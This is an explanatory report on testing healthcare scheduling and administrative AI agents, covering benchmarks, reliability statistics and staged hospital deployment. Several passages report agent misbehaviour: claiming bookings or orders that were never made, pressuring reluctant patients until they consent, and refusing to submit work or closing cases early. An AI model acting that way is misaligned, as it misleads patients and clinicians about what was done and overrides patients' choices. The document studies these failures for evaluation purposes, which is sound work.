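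The presenter is also likely to play an easy patient. *PatientAgentBench*, from Amazon's health AI team, gives each simulated patient one of six personalities. Agents were worst at judging how urgently sceptical, stoic or terse patients needed care, because such patients volunteer little. Personality affected GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, the most. Its average score for this skill was 0.79 points lower on a five-point scale with the hardest personality than with the easiest.

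The audience at a demonstration sees the new booking but not the rest of the records. The old appointment may still be in the calendar, or the agent may have changed something it should have left alone. The booking also looks the same on the screen whether the patient wanted the appointment or gave in after repeated pressure from the agent.

### Checking the record afterwards

Researchers can check all the relevant records by running the agent in a simulated EHR. *PhysicianBench*, from Stanford University, uses 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for written advice. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a FHIR server that holds one patient's de-identified record. The agent gets an instruction and tools to search the record, order tests, prescribe drugs, make referrals and create appointments, and anything it writes is saved to the server. After the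 agent stops, a program searches the server for the entries that should now exist, such as a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency.

The same method could test an agent on the case of the woman with suspected bowel cancer. The test could start with her urgent referral, a mistaken booking at the haemorrhoid clinic and an instruction to correct the mistake. Afterwards, the program would check that she had exactly one active Appointment, at the bowel clinic and within two weeks of the referral. It would also check that the old Appointment had the status "cancelled" and that no other patient's booking had changed. An agent that wrote "You're all set" without booking anything would fail.

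Such checks matter because agents often describe an action instead of taking it. When GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action in *PhysicianBench*, the main reason was that they had written the correct order in their notes but never created it in the record. A doctor who read the note would assume the test or referral had been ordered.

The 100 tasks contain 670 checkpoints. A language model grades some of them, such as whether a care plan is sound, because a program cannot check everything by searching the server. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task.

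An earlier benchmark, MedAgentBench (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), also used a FHIR server, with 300 tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates. Most need only one step, such as finding a test result or placing one order. The Stanford team also points out that an agent can get credit on MedAgentBench for an action it intended, without a check that the record changed. The tasks in the team's own benchmark take an average of 27 tool calls, so an agent has many more chances to go wrong.

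### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks report reliability with two main scores. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt, usually averaged over several runs, and pass^k is the share that it completes in all of k attempts. Each patient gets only one attempt, so pass@1 better estimates how many patients the agent would serve correctly. Comparing the two scores shows whether the agent fails at random or keeps failing the same tasks.

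Researchers took pass^k from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents in a simulated shop and airline. According to *PatientAgentBench*, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. These scores are too old to show whether healthcare is harder than retail or air travel for today's agents. The tests also define success differently. An airline agent succeeds if it makes the change the customer wants and the policy allows, while a clinic's agent may have to ask about symptoms first.

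GPT-5.5 had the best scores on *PhysicianBench* in May 2026. It completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1) and 28.0% on all three of three attempts (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^3 would have been about 10% (0.463^3). The actual figure is nearly three times as high, so the failures cluster in particular tasks.

| Successes in three runs | Tasks expected if all were equally hard | Tasks in the test |
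|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 0 | 15 | 38 |

The last column is reconstructed from the published averages, assuming that the researchers calculated the chance of at least one success in three attempts from each task's own success rate. The reconstruction matches their scores to the first decimal place.

This clustering would let a hospital automate part of its work by trying each kind of task several times, giving the agent the kinds it always completes and leaving the rest to staff. The hospital would still have difficulty recognising those kinds of task when they arrive. GPT-5.5 did best on tasks that involved investigating a problem or assessing risk, but it completed 54.9% of them, so the label "investigation" would not separate the safe cases from the others.

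Three successful runs in a row are weak evidence that a task is safe to automate. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing three runs in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a hospital would need about 300 runs without a failure.

### Insurance approval and care management

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tests agents on longer administrative work. Its 75 tasks are split equally among three roles. The agent prepares prior authorization requests for a clinic, reviews them for an insurer, or acts as a nurse in a care management programme, where it reads a patient's chart, contacts the patient, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

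The simulator contains 20 healthcare applications, which agents operate through 87 tools. Agents also have a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical policy. An agent cannot take back a case after submitting it or passing it on. A program then checks the records and the event log, a language model judges the written work, and the agent must pass both checks. People who worked through the tasks took an average of 21 steps.

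The researchers tested 30 combinations of a model and the software around it, and ran each task three times. The best was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with an average single-run success rate (pass@1) of 28.0% and a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 37%. It succeeded in all three runs (pass^3) on 18.7% of tasks, and no other agent did better on that measure. Its results varied widely across the three groups of tasks.

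| Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 tasks of each kind | pass@1 | Completed at least once in three runs | Completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing authorization requests | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Reviewing requests for an insurer | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |

In the insurer's reviews, the agent completed ten tasks every time, never completed 14, and was inconsistent on only one, so an insurer could learn which reviews to give it. In care management, it completed 12 tasks at least once but only one of them every time. Choosing its tasks carefully would not make it dependable there. It might handle the same patient well one day and badly the next, so someone would need to check every case.

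Chen and colleagues also classified the causes of all 5,886 failed runs.

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent misjudged medical evidence or misapplied a protocol |
| Unfinished work | 23.3% | It never took a required final action |
| Stopping or getting stuck | 15.6% | It ran out of time, went round in circles, closed the case early or refused to act |
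| Policy | 13.2% | It broke a rule, mostly by misreading the wording |
| Tool use | 10.7% | It used the software incorrectly |
| The test's own software | 1.0% | The agent was not at fault |
| Invented information | 0.8% | The agent made something up |

Invented information, the best-known weakness of language models, caused fewer failures than faults in the test itself did. In nearly 39% of failures, the agent got stuck or left the work unfinished. A hospital can catch many of these with deadlines if staff have time to take over the cases. Clinical reasoning errors are harder to catch because the agent may submit a complete set of documents with the wrong conclusion.

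More written guidance did not always help. Removing the handbook's procedures for each role lowered GPT-5.5's score on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%, but on authorization requests the model did slightly better without either the procedures or the medical policies than with only one of them. With only one set of documents, it kept checking and then refused to submit when it was unsure.

### A queue of cases, and an agent on the other side

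Staff rarely have just one case, so Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 25 tasks of a kind in one session. Their average pass@1 fell to 3.8%, from 20.9% and 24.4% respectively when they did the tasks separately. In the sessions that the researchers examined, a median of 21 cases were open at once. The agents started most cases and saved partial work but finished few. Neither submitted any authorization requests, so their few successes on authorization tasks were presumably cases where submitting one was not the right outcome.

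A lack of memory does not fully explain the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 could hold the entire session in its context, the text a model can take into account at once, but it finished about as few cases as GPT-5.5, which had to summarise earlier material several times. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by having ordinary software start a new session for each referral, which also keeps one patient's details out of another's case. A demonstration with one patient would not reveal the need for separate sessions.

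In another test, one copy of GPT-5.5 prepared authorization requests while a second reviewed them for the insurer. GPT-5.5 working alone had completed 30.4% of the 23 tasks that suited this arrangement, but the two copies together completed none. Most cases never got a decision from the insurer's medical director. Five tasks required a call between the clinic's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but neither agent asked for one, though two such calls took place in other cases.

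The drop to zero is less surprising given that both sides had to do everything right and GPT-5.5 completed only about a third of insurer reviews on its own. If the two sides had succeeded independently, they would have completed about two of the 23 tasks together. Still, two agents that each look acceptable in their own company's demonstration may leave a patient without a decision when they interact.

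### Getting a "yes" from a reluctant patient

Care management programmes are voluntary. In 337 of the failed runs, a simulated patient declined to join, and the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. Chen and colleagues call this illegitimate consent and count it as a failure. It makes up 5.7% of all failures. It could occur only in the care management tasks, where it happened in about 15% of the 30 agents' 2,250 attempts.

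A hospital that counted enrolments would record each of these patients as a success. The same could happen if it counted appointments. If the woman with suspected bowel cancer turns down a colonoscopy because she is frightened, the agent should explain once why her doctor wants it and offer her a call with a nurse. Rewording the offer five times would put the appointment in the calendar, but she might not turn up and might trust the clinic less. An agent can easily keep asking long after a clerk with other callers waiting would have given up.

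Ordinary code could limit this by ending the attempt after a second refusal, recording her decision and alerting the doctor. Someone would still have to decide whether "I'll think about it" counts as a refusal. The 15% figure is a poor guide to how often real patients would give in, because a language model played the patients and may yield more easily than a frightened person.

### Completing the task without asking about symptoms

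*PatientAgentBench* is the closest of the four benchmarks to ordinary scheduling. It has 1,200 invented scenarios and gives the agent 15 tools for finding doctors, searching for free times, booking and cancelling visits, requesting refills and updating a patient's details. The simulated patient has a background story that the agent must draw out by asking questions. Two language models read the conversation and the log of tool calls, and score the agent from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The pass mark is 3. The table gives July 2026 pass rates for five of the ten models on four of these qualities.

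| Model | Task completion | Accurate workflow | Clinical safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 91% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 95% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 58% | 56% | 32% |

A buyer who looked only at task completion could hardly tell these models apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro addressed almost every request, but in nearly two-thirds of conversations it did not adequately assess how urgently the patient needed care. All the agents handled obvious emergencies reliably. They had more trouble when patients with complicated illnesses made routine requests, such as changing pharmacies, and the agents simply carried them out.

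Stronger models also made fewer false confirmations. Qwen3-Next-80B often told patients it had booked an appointment when it had not called any tool. The strongest models did not do this, but some of Anthropic's models told patients their visit was on 2 July when the tool had booked 3 July. The audience at a demonstration could miss that error because they would hear a plausible date and see a real booking.

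The results also show how much the software around a model can matter. The Amazon team built a second version of the agent with the same model but added instructions for clinical screening and safety. This version passed nearly 99% of conversations on every quality. The team wrote the new instructions after seeing the first results, so the improvement may be smaller on scenarios that test something else.

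### Working through the screen

Many administrative systems have no interface for other programs, so some agents have to read the screen and click, as a clerk would. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on an imitation EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system, which the researchers based on more than 100 hours of watching staff at work. The 135 tasks cover prior authorization, denied insurance claims and orders for medical equipment.

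In one task, the agent opens a 67-year-old woman's referral for an eye check, works out whether her insurer requires prior authorization, records the answer and removes the referral from the work list. In some equipment-order tasks, a document is missing or invalid, and the agent succeeds only if it stops without completing the order. A salesperson has little reason to demonstrate this, but a hospital needs to know whether the agent will stop in such cases.

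An average task has about 13 parts, and the agent must get them all right. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 82.8% of the parts, more than any other agent, but only 26.7% of the whole tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most whole tasks, 36.3%. If GPT-5.4's errors had been spread evenly over all the parts, it would have completed only about 9% of the tasks, so its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. Someone who watched it fill in individual forms would see it succeed more than four times in five, even though it failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

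Bedi and colleagues found that when an insurer's website asked for a detail the agents had not collected from the EHR, they rarely went back for it. Agents avoided downloading and uploading files, although they had the tools to do so. They also lost track of details from earlier screens because they had not saved them in the available notes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on equipment orders, which follow a standard sequence. It completed 11 of 15 equipment orders, compared with a quarter of the tasks on denied claims.

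The set-up affected the scores at least as much as the choice of model. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* results page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.8% with the researchers' standard software and screenshots of each page. The same model reached 36.3% with Anthropic's own software for operating computers, and 51.9% with the standard software and a text description of the buttons and fields instead of screenshots. Agents using the standard software completed more than 90% of tasks when they had step-by-step instructions for each one.

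The last result suggests that many failures happened because the agent did not know the procedure, which a hospital could partly fix by writing its procedures down in detail. But to write step-by-step instructions, someone must know the right steps for the case in advance. When that is possible, a fixed script may work as well as an agent.

Training on similar tasks also helped. After training on examples from 100 of the tasks, Qwen 3.5, a smaller model, completed 40% of the other 35. That was 23 percentage points more than before training and 14 more than the best general-purpose model. The lead over that model was only about five tasks, and all the tasks used the same imitation systems, so the gain might not carry over to another insurer's website.

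### How quickly scores go out of date

Models have improved since the benchmarks came out, so a score means little without its date.

| Benchmark | Date | Best agent | Result in one attempt | Result in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdminBench, from Bedi and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% of tasks | Not reported |
| *PhysicianBench* | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% of tasks | 28.0% |
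| χ-Bench, from Chen and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% of tasks | 18.7% |
| HealthAdminBench, in Anthropic's own version | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% of tasks | One attempt only |
| *PatientAgentBench* | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Adequate triage in 88% of conversations | Not reported |

The rise from 36.3% to 51.9% on HealthAdminBench in two months is partly due to changes in the test set-up. Anthropic ran the June test itself, and Steel.dev notes that the company gave the agent a file of instructions for each website and used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade the written answers. Anthropic says its results are not directly comparable with the original ones. In the June test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2%, above the 36.3% that the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored in April.

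χ-Bench also has a newer record. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* credits it to Claude Opus 4.8, so 28.0% is the best score from May, not the current one. The leading models in December 2026 are newer than any in the table and would probably do better.

Progress is harder to follow because developers choose which tests to report. The healthcare part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two versions of HealthBench but not HealthAdminBench. HealthBench grades written replies in conversations about health without requiring the model to use tools. A better HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can get a referral through an insurer's website.

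### How far to trust the benchmarks

These benchmarks are small. With 75 tasks, the confidence interval for the best χ-Bench score is 17 percentage points wide, so the agent in first place may not be better than the one in third. A difference between 28% and 24% is not a good reason for a hospital to choose one product over another.

Language models also do much of the grading. When Chen and colleagues replaced their Claude grader with GLM-5.2, a model from another company, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while that of GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which cut Claude's lead from seven points to less than one. The original grader may have favoured a model from its own family, though an agent based on a GLM model also lost about two points under the new grader. A healthcare worker who reviewed nine runs by Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the Claude grader on eight, but nine runs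 are too few to show whether that grader was biased.

In *PatientAgentBench*, the two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two highest scorers. But they were stricter than human clinicians, and their clinical safety scores averaged almost a point lower. The graders and clinicians were within one point of each other in 79–93% of conversations, depending on the quality being graded, though one point can be the difference between a pass and a fail. Clinicians agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the graders.

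A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong human baseline for all their tasks. An experienced coordinator would surely complete more than 28%, but probably not 100%, because one missing detail fails the whole case. An agent that completes 50% and hands over the rest could be worth having if staff would complete 60%, but not if they would complete 98%.

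Most of the tests gave agents few of the guardrails a hospital would add, so their results may overstate the danger. A gate would stop some wrong submissions, but staff would then have to do those tasks themselves. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how much work an agent can take over than of how many patients it would harm.

High scores may come to overstate a model's ability. The tasks in some benchmarks are public, so they can end up in the training data for new models, which may then do well because they have seen the answers. *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks in which 92% did not address this problem and 94% did not test whether a model copes with changed conditions. *PatientAgentBench* can generate new scenarios on demand, which makes memorising harder, but most models already score close to 100%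 on its task completion measure, so it no longer separates them.

Benchmark publishers can have something to sell, just like people who give demonstrations. Actava AI, the company behind χ-Bench, announced it under the headline *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). The 72% is the best agent's failure rate on 75 simulated tasks from three areas of insurance and care management, a tiny part of American healthcare. Amazon, which built *PatientAgentBench*, sells agents that answer patients' calls.

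Most of these weaknesses are worse in a demonstration, which usually has only a handful of tasks, an interested party as the judge and no comparison with staff. Its one advantage is that the buyer sees the actual product, with its guardrails, perhaps connected to the hospital's own calendar. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark and dispute its results. For example, replacing the grader in χ-Bench revealed a weakness in its ranking, and outsiders can't run a similar check on a video of a demonstration.

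The most serious gap for scheduling is coverage. χ-Bench and HealthAdminBench deal mainly with American insurance rules, which create much work that a clinic in England does not have. *PhysicianBench* tests decisions that doctors make. Only 14% of the scenarios in *PatientAgentBench* are mainly about finding or seeing a provider, and all its conversations are in text, so it does not test for the mishearings that affect voice agents. CareConnect's developers tested plain booking, but on scenarios they wrote themselves. A 28% score on insurance and care management tasks cannot be read as a 72% failure rate for moving eye tests, and an agent that scores 100% for task completion could still send the woman with rectal bleeding to the wrong clinic.

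## Testing an agent before and during its release

A hospital has to test an agent on referrals like that woman's, under the hospital's own booking rules, to find out whether the agent would send her to the wrong clinic. Testing can begin with invented patients and move gradually toward real ones as the evidence improves.

### The stages of testing

In a cautious release, the agent passes through six stages.

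| Stage | What it can reveal | What it hides | A reason to go no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | False confirmations, failed tool calls and broken rules, over thousands of cases | What real patients leave out | A missed emergency or a change to the wrong patient's record |
| Clinicians playing patients | Unsafe replies in a live conversation | Real fear, confusion and illness | A reply that could cause serious harm |
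| Replay of past cases | Misread letters and wrong clinics in the hospital's own referrals | Answers to questions nobody asked at the time | An urgent referral treated as routine |
| Shadow mode | Problems with live calendars and today's mix of cases | How patients respond to the agent | More serious errors than staff make on the same cases |
| Supervised use | Real patients' reactions | Errors that the supervisor also misses | More corrections than a limit set in advance |
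| Limited autonomy | Whether patients reach the right clinic when nobody checks each step | Rare harms, and tasks outside the limits | A serious harm, or fewer completed visits than before |

When the model, prompt or rules change, the agent should go through some of these stages again, because the earlier results are for a system the hospital no longer uses.

### Simulated patients and old referrals

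In a simulated case, a language model usually plays the patient, working from a written history. The simulator in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* used histories based on real health records and gave details only when the agent asked for them. The researchers deleted any wording that revealed how urgently the patient needed care, so that it would not influence the doctors reviewing the cases.

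Simulated patients can still volunteer too much information. For *AgentClinic*, a test of diagnostic agents, three doctors rated 20 simulated consultations. They gave the patients an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism and found them too wordy. A simulated patient may mention her bleeding without being asked, when a real patient might say only that she can't come on Thursday.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows how much testing with real people can matter. Three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given ten medical scenarios directly. When 1,298 members of the public worked through the same scenarios, those who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used other sources of their choice. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. The study used GPT-4o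 and other models of its generation. Newer models may be better at getting the relevant details from users, but a hospital has to check this with real people.

Replaying past cases tests a different skill, because the agent has to work from real letters and charts. Duke ran a small replay when it tested its cancer scheduling tool on 30 past cases. A hospital has to cut off each record at the moment the referral arrived. If a patient's chart already contains her colonoscopy report, the agent will choose the bowel clinic based on a result that wasn't available at the time.

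*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that high accuracy on past data does not show that a tool is useful, and calls for tests on representative, consecutive patients. For referrals, this means testing the agent on everything that arrived in a given month, including illegible faxes and letters that staff lost. One month may contain few cancers, so the hospital should add older cases in which a diagnosis came late. The original booking may also have been wrong, so when the agent's choice differs from it, a clinician can judge between the two without knowing which was the agent's.

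### Hippocratic AI's test calls

Hippocratic AI has the largest programme in which clinicians play patients. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, judged 306,965 interactions with the company's agent, or about 47 each. The clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Specially trained nurses at the company then reviewed each flag and rated its severity, and doctors decided the complex cases.

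Over four versions of the system, the share of correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% to 0.08%, and advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero. Test calls are a good way to find and fix faults. They also let clinicians act out emergencies, whereas a hospital might wait months for enough real ones.

The final error rate of 0.42% is less certain than it looks. Nurses review only what callers flag, so they never see the errors that callers overlook. If callers overlook one error in five, the true rate is 0.53% (0.42 ÷ 0.8). The reported total of interactions also covers all four versions, and the width of the published confidence interval suggests that only about 64,000 of them involved the final version.

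The company's published figures for Polaris 1.0 also differ. A 2025 preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives 96.79% correct advice, while the 2026 paper gives 93.23%. That gap of 3.56 percentage points is larger than the 2.59-point improvement from Polaris 1.0 to 3.0 in the preprint. Presumably the company rescored the calls or counted different ones.

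For scheduling, the programme's main limitation is that it graded medical advice, so an agent could give perfect advice in every call and still book the wrong day.

Clinicians who play patients in tests also differ from most real patients. They know which symptoms matter and what to call them, they are not frightened or in pain, and they lose nothing if the agent books the wrong clinic. A nurse can pretend to be a confused 80-year-old, but she still understands the agent's questions and has to misunderstand them on purpose. Some needs become clear only in real use. In an interview with NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a medical podcast, Hippocratic AI's chief executive described a hospice project in which the agent did not give families as much emotional support as they needed.

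Hippocratic AI says on its website that more than 200 million live interactions confirm its test results (*Built For Trust*). To check this claim, an outsider would need to know how the company finds errors in live calls, since patients are much less likely than nurses to recognise wrong advice.

### The comparison with human clinicians

Mukherjee and colleagues also compare the agent with human clinicians. They report that the clinicians' advice was correct 81.16% of the time, wrong but harmless 14.72% of the time, and likely to cause minor harm 4.12% of the time. Polaris 4.0's advice was correct 99.90% of the time, and all its errors were harmless.

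The gap of nearly 19 points may well be partly real, but its size depends on how the agent and the clinicians were compared. The 99.90% covers all connected calls, including those with no medical question, which are unlikely to contain wrong medical advice. If only one call in ten included advice, an error rate of 0.1% across all calls would be 1% of the calls with advice. The human score is comparable only if the clinicians handled the same mix of calls with the same reference material, and the graders did not know whether they were judging a person.

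The rules of a test can also favour the AI system. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared a Google system with clinicians who had to interview patients without giving individual medical advice. The system never definitely broke this rule, while family doctors did so in 15% of scenarios, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5%. Doctors normally give such advice whenever they see fit, so the test penalised them for doing part of their job. The definition of advice was also uncertain, since three raters agreed on only 80% of turns in earlier conversations.

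A hospital buying a scheduling agent needs to compare it with the coordinator it would replace, who can open the chart and phone a colleague. The fair test is whether the agent chooses the right clinic as often as the coordinator does.

### Running in the shadow of staff

Shadow mode allows that comparison on current cases, provided the coordinators cannot see the agent's proposals. Unlike a replay, it exposes the agent to incomplete records, system outages and frequent calendar changes.

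If the agent and the coordinators agree on 940 of 1,000 referrals, a clinician should review the 60 disagreements without knowing which choices were the agent's. The clinician should also review a sample of the agreements, because both may have wrongly sent a patient to the haemorrhoid clinic. Sometimes the right referral becomes clear only when a specialist sees the patient, so the hospital may have to wait for the first appointments before scoring the agent.

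Wu and colleagues also plan to use shadow mode to collect naturally occurring errors for clinicians to label. Those errors would be a better test of ClinGuard than the five artificial faults.

In shadow mode, the agent cannot speak to anyone. If it would have asked the woman whether her bleeding was heavier and the coordinator did not, her answer is unknown. Once the coordinator has made a booking, the record also reflects the coordinator's choices, not the agent's. Shadow mode therefore mostly tests one step at a time, and it can miss the errors that arise when an agent builds on its own earlier mistake.

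### Supervised use and limited autonomy

In supervised use, the agent deals with real patients while a person watches and can step in. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set beforehand, but they corrected or added to up to six. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

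It is good practice to decide in advance what would justify stopping, because a team that has spent a year on an agent will be tempted to explain away its errors. The six corrected conversations deserve as much attention as the absence of stops. A hospital should record what the agent would have done without each correction, since nobody will be there to correct it at the next stage.

Supervision has to be fast enough for the task. The protocol for *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, a Chinese trial with heart patients, has researchers review the system's logs daily. The system cannot alert staff, so patients are told to call a doctor or the emergency services if they have symptoms such as chest pain. That may be reasonable for a health education tool that patients consult when they choose, but an agent that answers a clinic's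 phone needs someone who can take over during the call.

Limited autonomy means letting the agent act alone on a few tasks, for a few clinics or at certain hours. WellSpan Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, first let Hippocratic AI's agent answer questions about opening hours, directions and parking, and later let it schedule primary care appointments. Starting with easy tasks limits harm, but correct answers about parking are little evidence that an agent can place a cancer referral.

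Automation can expand quickly once it starts. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, April 2025) states that more than 95% of Hippocratic AI's patient calls could run on "auto-pilot".

### How many clean cases are enough

A run of cases without harm shows only that harm is probably rarer than some limit. If the chance of a harmful event in each case is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

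(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases with no harmful event | Upper limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 98 | About 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even with the results from the 98 Google conversations, the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could be as high as one in 33. A hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a harmful event to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If one harmful event occurs in n cases, the upper limit on the rate becomes about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 47,000 cases to rule out the same rate.

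Hippocratic AI's final test version gave no advice that risked severe harm in roughly 64,000 interactions, which puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1 in 21,000. The true rate could be far lower, but at that limit, 10 million calls would include about 470 with such advice. Even a very large test therefore cannot rule out harm at the scale at which the company now operates.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice every harmful event. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A case without a harmful event counts only if one could have happened. If one scheduling call in 500 involves an emergency, 30,000 calls contain about 60. If the agent misses none of them, the hospital can conclude only that it misses fewer than 5% of emergencies (3/60). Test calls in which clinicians act out emergencies can supply the rest of the evidence much faster than ordinary calls.

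The same problem arises with groups of patients. If one caller in ten speaks Spanish, 30,000 calls without a failure include 3,000 in Spanish, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 for those callers.

### Duke's planned trial

Even a perfect safety record would not show that an agent helps patients. To test whether ClinGuard does, Wu and colleagues plan a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital unit starts with usual care and the units switch to the new system at random times. Suppose six units take part and one switches each month, starting in month two. In month four, three units use the system and three don't, so the researchers can compare the two groups in the same month and each unit with its own past. This helps separate the system's effect from that of a winter surge. Every unit eventually gets the system, which makes it easier to persuade them all to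 join.

After a unit switches, the agent first runs in shadow mode while the researchers tune the checks and measure normal delays. It then works with human approval. The two main outcomes are how long a nursing facility placement takes and how often staff have to redo a transaction. The researchers will also count near-misses and the errors the checks intercept, and compare results between patient groups.

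A safety and operations board will oversee triggers, set before the trial, for reducing the agent's autonomy or shutting it down. Each trigger needs a number to be useful. For example, the board might shut the agent down after one packet goes out with the wrong patient's records, and reduce its autonomy if, for two weeks, placements take 20% longer than before.

The trial's result will depend heavily on how it defines a completed placement. If a facility's refusal counted as completion, as it does in ClinGuard's example pathway, the system could look faster just by collecting refusals sooner. The units also compete for the same nursing beds. If units with the system send their packets earlier, they may take beds from patients in the other units, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit to the hospital as a whole. Because people will approve every action that reaches anyone outside the hospital,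 the trial cannot show whether the agent is safe on its own.

### Results from real patients

Prospective studies, which follow patients from the start instead of looking back through records, are still uncommon for clinical agents. Ardic (2026), a short review, found that the evidence is mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks. The randomised trial of a referral chatbot at two health centres is one exception, though the chatbot did not book or route anything itself.

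*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study that compared a structured agent for helping people prepare for a doctor's visit with a plain chatbot based on the same model. After the conversation, 73.8% of the structured agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's users. Clinicians who did not know the study's design found both similarly safe, but rated the structured agent's preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations, compared with 50.6% for the chatbot.

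The clinicians' ratings and the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a hospital that collects only satisfaction scores may miss what a clinician would notice. However, only 802 of the 5,960 people assigned to a group had a conversation that counted in the analysis, and the clinicians reviewed only conversations that covered everything the patient had asked for. The follow-up survey two weeks later covered just 95 conversations, so the study provides little evidence about the visits themselves.

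The largest rollout with published numbers is WellSpan's. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a 13-month study in which the agent held nearly two million conversations. It came to handle more than half of the primary care appointments made by phone, and the call centres went from covering half of WellSpan's primary care practices to all of them. Fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. These figures are impressive for access, but they don't show how many bookings were correct or whether patients saw a doctor sooner. The study also had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

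WellSpan also tried the agent for coaching patients before a colonoscopy. Of 1,627 patients who had agreed to the calls, 30.8% completed a full conversation. The average rating was 8.65 out of 10, but only 460 patients gave a rating, and people who hang up early rarely stay to give a low one. For the woman with suspected bowel cancer, the useful measure would be how many patients arrived with a bowel clean enough to examine.

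In another Hippocratic AI project, 18.2% of Spanish-speaking patients agreed to take a stool test for bowel cancer, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. The higher rate is encouraging because Spanish-speaking patients usually have lower screening rates. But both groups spoke to the same agent, so the result doesn't show whether the agent did better than a person would have. Patients who agree to a test also still have several steps to take before completing it.

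### Retesting after a change

When a new version of an agent arrives, a hospital can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and reviewing only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 2,000 referrals, clinicians read only those 40. Suppose the new version is right in 30 of them and wrong in ten. It is better on average, but the hospital should still reject it if the ten include urgent cancer referrals that the old version handled correctly.

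A small change to one clinic's rules may need only this replay and a few days in shadow mode. A new language model can change any part of the agent's behaviour, so it should go through every stage again, though the later stages can be shorter if the early results match. Hospitals also need a way to detect unannounced changes. About 98% of the 49 healthcare agent studies reviewed in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) lacked one.

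Language models can help review an agent's replies. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model and doctors at the Mayo Clinic graded the same 1,285 replies to patients' questions about surgery and agreed on 93.1%. The model flagged about 90% of the wrong replies and about 5% of the right ones. At those rates, if 20 of 10,000 replies were wrong, it would flag 18 of them, along with about 540 correct replies. Doctors would read about 560 replies instead of 10,000, but they wouldn't see the other two wrong ones.

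### Can trials keep up?

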